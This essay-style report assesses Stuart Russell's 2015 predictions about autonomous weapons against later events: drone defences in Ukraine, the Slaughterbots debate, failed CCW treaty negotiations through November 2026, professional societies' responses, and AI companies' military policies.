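In his 2015 comment, Russell predicted weapons that would leave people "utterly defenceless". The war has produced defences, but some of the most effective work only against remotely piloted drones. Jamming radio signals and listening for them both fail against a drone that has no antenna. Jamming satellite navigation, another common defence, doesn't work against a drone that steers by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

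Physical barriers work the same way whether a person or software is flying the drone. A March 2026 photograph in *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) shows soldiers hanging nets over a road between Izium and Sloviansk. Ukraine also sends interceptor drones to ram incoming ones, and it has opened its combat footage to more than 100 companies so that they can train software to hunt enemy drones. So autonomy is improving defence as well as attack.

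An army can protect a supply road with nets and interceptors, but a city can't protect every street this way. Zaporizhzhia had air defences and a commander who knew about the new drones, but one still got through and killed three people near a petrol station. "Utterly defenceless" is close to accurate for the people at that station, though it overstates the danger to soldiers under a net.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

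The war in Ukraine is also relevant to an argument that began with *Slaughterbots*, the short film that Russell took to Geneva in November 2017. He made it with the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from technology, because he was tired of seeing Terminators in news stories. In the film, an arms executive demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that flies at a person's head and fires a shaped charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these quadcopters to kill university students and members of the US Congress.

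Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but objected to the film's assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes in full: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

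Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered Scharre point by point. In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre noted that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but still disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react. He considered that as much a matter of sociology and politics as of engineering.

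Scharre was right about defences, at least where an army has time to build them. His position on terrorists was subtler than his list suggests. In his final contribution to the debate, in 2018, he wrote that they already had access to the basic technology, and he predicted more mass drone attacks by armed groups after one of them sent 13 homemade aircraft against a Russian air base in Syria. But he doubted that such groups could operate on the scale shown in the film.

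Russell has the stronger argument about control. He warned in his memoir that a black market would probably emerge even if states banned small anti-personnel weapons and kept the large ones. Russia's drones partly support this, since they run on Nvidia computers that the company doesn't sell in Russia but resellers supply anyway. But the buyer was a state with factories and an intelligence service, so this is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

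The remaining obstacle is mass production, since a small group could convert a few dozen hobby drones but couldn't build a million. The attack in the film therefore depends on a government making such weapons in enormous numbers and then losing control of some of them. Ukraine and Russia have shown that states can make small drones by the million, though they have so far chosen to have human pilots fly almost all of them.

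## What governments and AI researchers did: treaty, arms race and the call to take a stand

Russell wrote in 2015 that the Geneva talks would soon either produce a treaty on autonomous weapons or leave a status quo leading "inevitably to an arms race". Eleven and a half years later, no treaty exists. In November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to continue the talks until 2028.

### The blinding-laser precedent

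Russell's model for success was the CCW's 1995 protocol, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely, although the US Army was developing one and a Chinese company was offering another for sale.

Any of the CCW's 128 members can veto a proposal, and the same rule applied in 1995. No major power then cared enough about blinding lasers to veto a ban on them. Armies could give them up without changing how they fought, and they kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomy is worth far more to armies because it is software that can go into almost any weapon. The CCW has added only one protocol since 1995, a 2003 agreement on clearing unexploded munitions.

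### From informal meetings to votes in New York

After three years of informal meetings, the CCW's member states set up the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

The first serious attempt to start treaty negotiations failed at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many states wanted a mandate to negotiate, but others, including Russia, the United States and India, opposed it. The conference agreed only to ten more days of expert talks in 2022.

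Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its disarmament committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

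The full Assembly adopted the first resolution by 152 votes to 4 and the second by 166 to 3. Support for a treaty was weaker than these majorities suggest, because the resolutions requested reports, consultations and further work in Geneva. The United States voted for the first two while opposing any binding agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, 163 states have since declared in a committee vote that they were ready to launch negotiations.

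The experts in Geneva had a mandate from 2023 to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of these states belonged to the CCW and made up a majority of its members. The organisation, which monitors the talks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also counted 130 states that favoured a binding instrument of some kind.

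### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The experts' mandate expired in 2026, so the Review Conference had to decide what to do next. In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow that year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for the same one-year timetable.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued in informal sessions to get around its veto (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

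About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to a 2026 Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the majority lost. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), most states began the week supporting a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had offered weaker alternatives to all its operative parts, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday night the majority gave up the protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and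 non-binding elements" instead.

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, with the experts reporting back in 2028. Nobody has settled whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any member can still veto it.

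Delegates disagreed about how much they had achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ambassador, Julien Thöni, expected the next two years to clarify which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty".

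The ministry is right that the CCW had never agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, rather than only elements of one. But states can still veto a treaty there, as they could before, and Løvold concludes that those that want one will have to negotiate it elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, although Russia, China and the United States stayed out of both treaties.

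### How positions changed after 2015

In his *Nature* comment, Russell described the positions of five countries. The right-hand column below draws on Stanciuc's article and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), both of which summarize the Guardian's reporting.

| Country | Position in Russell's comment, 2015 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own weapons reviews make a treaty unnecessary | Against binding rules; five more years of talks |
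| United Kingdom | The same | Against binding rules |
| Israel | The same | Against binding rules |
| Germany | Will not let a machine alone decide over life and death | Joined the 50-state call, then backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| Japan | No plans for robots that kill with no human in the loop | Against binding rules |

Britain has shifted its position slightly since 2015, when it saw no need for any new rules. By 2023 it had joined the United States and several allies in proposing a non-binding text that spelled out which autonomous weapons existing law prohibits. But it did not join the 50-state call in October 2026, and two EU diplomats told Politico that it resisted binding rules at the conference.

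Some support for a treaty was weak, as Germany showed by taking two positions in one autumn. France also signed the October call, then asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.

Russell did not name Russia among the objectors in his comment, but it did more than any other state to block negotiations in 2026. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries, which is fair as far as the result is concerned, since the United States did not want a binding treaty either.

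### Is there an arms race, and did the missing treaty cause it?

In an arms race, each rival builds weapons faster because the other is building them. Neither large drone purchases nor a single country's enthusiasm is enough to show that this is happening.

The clearest evidence of rivalry comes from the Pentagon. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing China's advantage in numbers. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Russia and Ukraine have also copied each other's use of terminal guidance. So a race in military autonomy is under way. It is less certain that states are racing to build weapons that choose human targets, because "autonomous" in military budgets and press releases often means only that a machine can navigate by itself.

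The war in Ukraine explains much of this race. Jamming gave both armies an urgent reason to put recognition software on drones, one they would have had whatever diplomats had agreed. War also strains existing treaties. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations.

But the war can't explain everything, because the Americans justified Replicator by reference to China. A treaty that both countries had joined might have limited what they built, but it would have had to come early, and the countries with most to gain from autonomous weapons could block it. Their wish to build the weapons explains both the race and the missing treaty better than either explains the other. Russell was right that states would compete without a treaty, but the record doesn't support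 the word "inevitably", or show that a treaty would have stopped them.

### What the professional societies did

Russell had asked AI researchers' professional societies to hold debates, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers and let members vote. He wrote that doing nothing is a vote for continued development.

Individual researchers responded within two months. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it. About 4,500 researchers and 26,000 other people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In a pledge released in 2018, some 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations promised not to help build such weapons.

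The large societies did less:

- ACM, the main society for computer scientists, printed arguments for and against a ban in its magazine in December 2015. Its 2018 code of ethics tells members to avoid harm but takes no position on autonomous weapons.
- IEEE, the engineers' society, sponsored a draft set of ethical guidelines in 2016 with a chapter on autonomous weapons that favoured meaningful human control. The draft was the work of a committee and did not commit IEEE.
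- AAAI, the society for AI researchers, adopted a general code of conduct modelled on ACM's, and since 2018 has run an annual conference on AI and ethics with ACM.

Russell therefore got the debates he had asked for and some position papers, but there is no public sign that any of the three societies held a member vote on a ban. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence did sign the 2018 pledge.

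AI researchers might well have voted for Russell's position. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected much less to work on military logistics. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to. The question was also about what researchers should work on, and someone who refuses to build a weapon may still doubt that a treaty would work.

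### What AI companies will supply

Researchers had the most influence when their employers needed them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, although he had signed the 2015 letter and DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge.

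OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it appears because the Pentagon's 2023 directive does not ban weapons that select their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a senior review of some weapons. As a second safeguard, OpenAI said its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons themselves.

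Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic's objection was narrower than Russell's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. He offered to help with research to make the weapons more reliable.

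By 2026 none of these three companies supported the pledge of permanent refusal that thousands of researchers had signed. The companies' policies may matter less than the publicity suggests, because armies can equip drones like those used in Ukraine without a leading AI company's help.

### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban usually argue that nobody could enforce it, or that it would lead to more civilian deaths. Evan Ackerman made both arguments in *IEEE Spectrum* the day after the open letter appeared. He wrote that someone would build the weapons anyway, because the technology was cheap and useful for other purposes. He also argued that armed robots might behave better than soldiers, because they could hold fire until they were certain of a target, even if they were destroyed as a result. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had long argued that a machine without fear or anger might commit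 fewer war crimes. In 2018, the United States told the CCW that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties.

Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh replied in the same magazine a few days later. They pointed out that chemical weapons are also easy to make, but the treaty against them has kept them rare. They also found Ackerman's position on civilian lives inconsistent, because if trained soldiers from law-abiding countries follow the rules of war so badly that robots would do better, there is no reason to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to follow those rules.

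The second reply is strong. A law-abiding army might use precise weapons well, but a ban would also apply to armies that don't care whom they hit. An army could also gain much of the precision by letting software cancel a human's attack but not start one. That compromise fails when jamming cuts the link to the human.

The reply about enforcement is weaker. Inspectors can look for chemical plants and stockpiles, but a software update could turn a legal piloted drone into an illegal autonomous one. Russell came close to conceding this in 2023. A ban could still discourage open mass production, which his worst case requires, but it would do less to prevent small-scale cheating.

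### A ban on small weapons only

Russell later proposed a fallback aimed at this worst case, in which states would ban small anti-personnel weapons but keep autonomous tanks, ships and aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a precedent, because its signatories gave up exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. A size limit is also easier to check than a limit on software, because an inspector can weigh a drone.

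Armies would give up little under such a ban, since they mostly want larger charges. It would also leave out the weapons in the reported attacks so far, because their charges are too large. The Kargu-2, for example, carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, so a ban with a limit near 400 grams would not cover it.

The compromise might win over governments that fear swarms but want to keep larger autonomous weapons. It would not have satisfied Russia, which refused to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions" in November 2026, before anyone had discussed how large the prohibited weapons should be.
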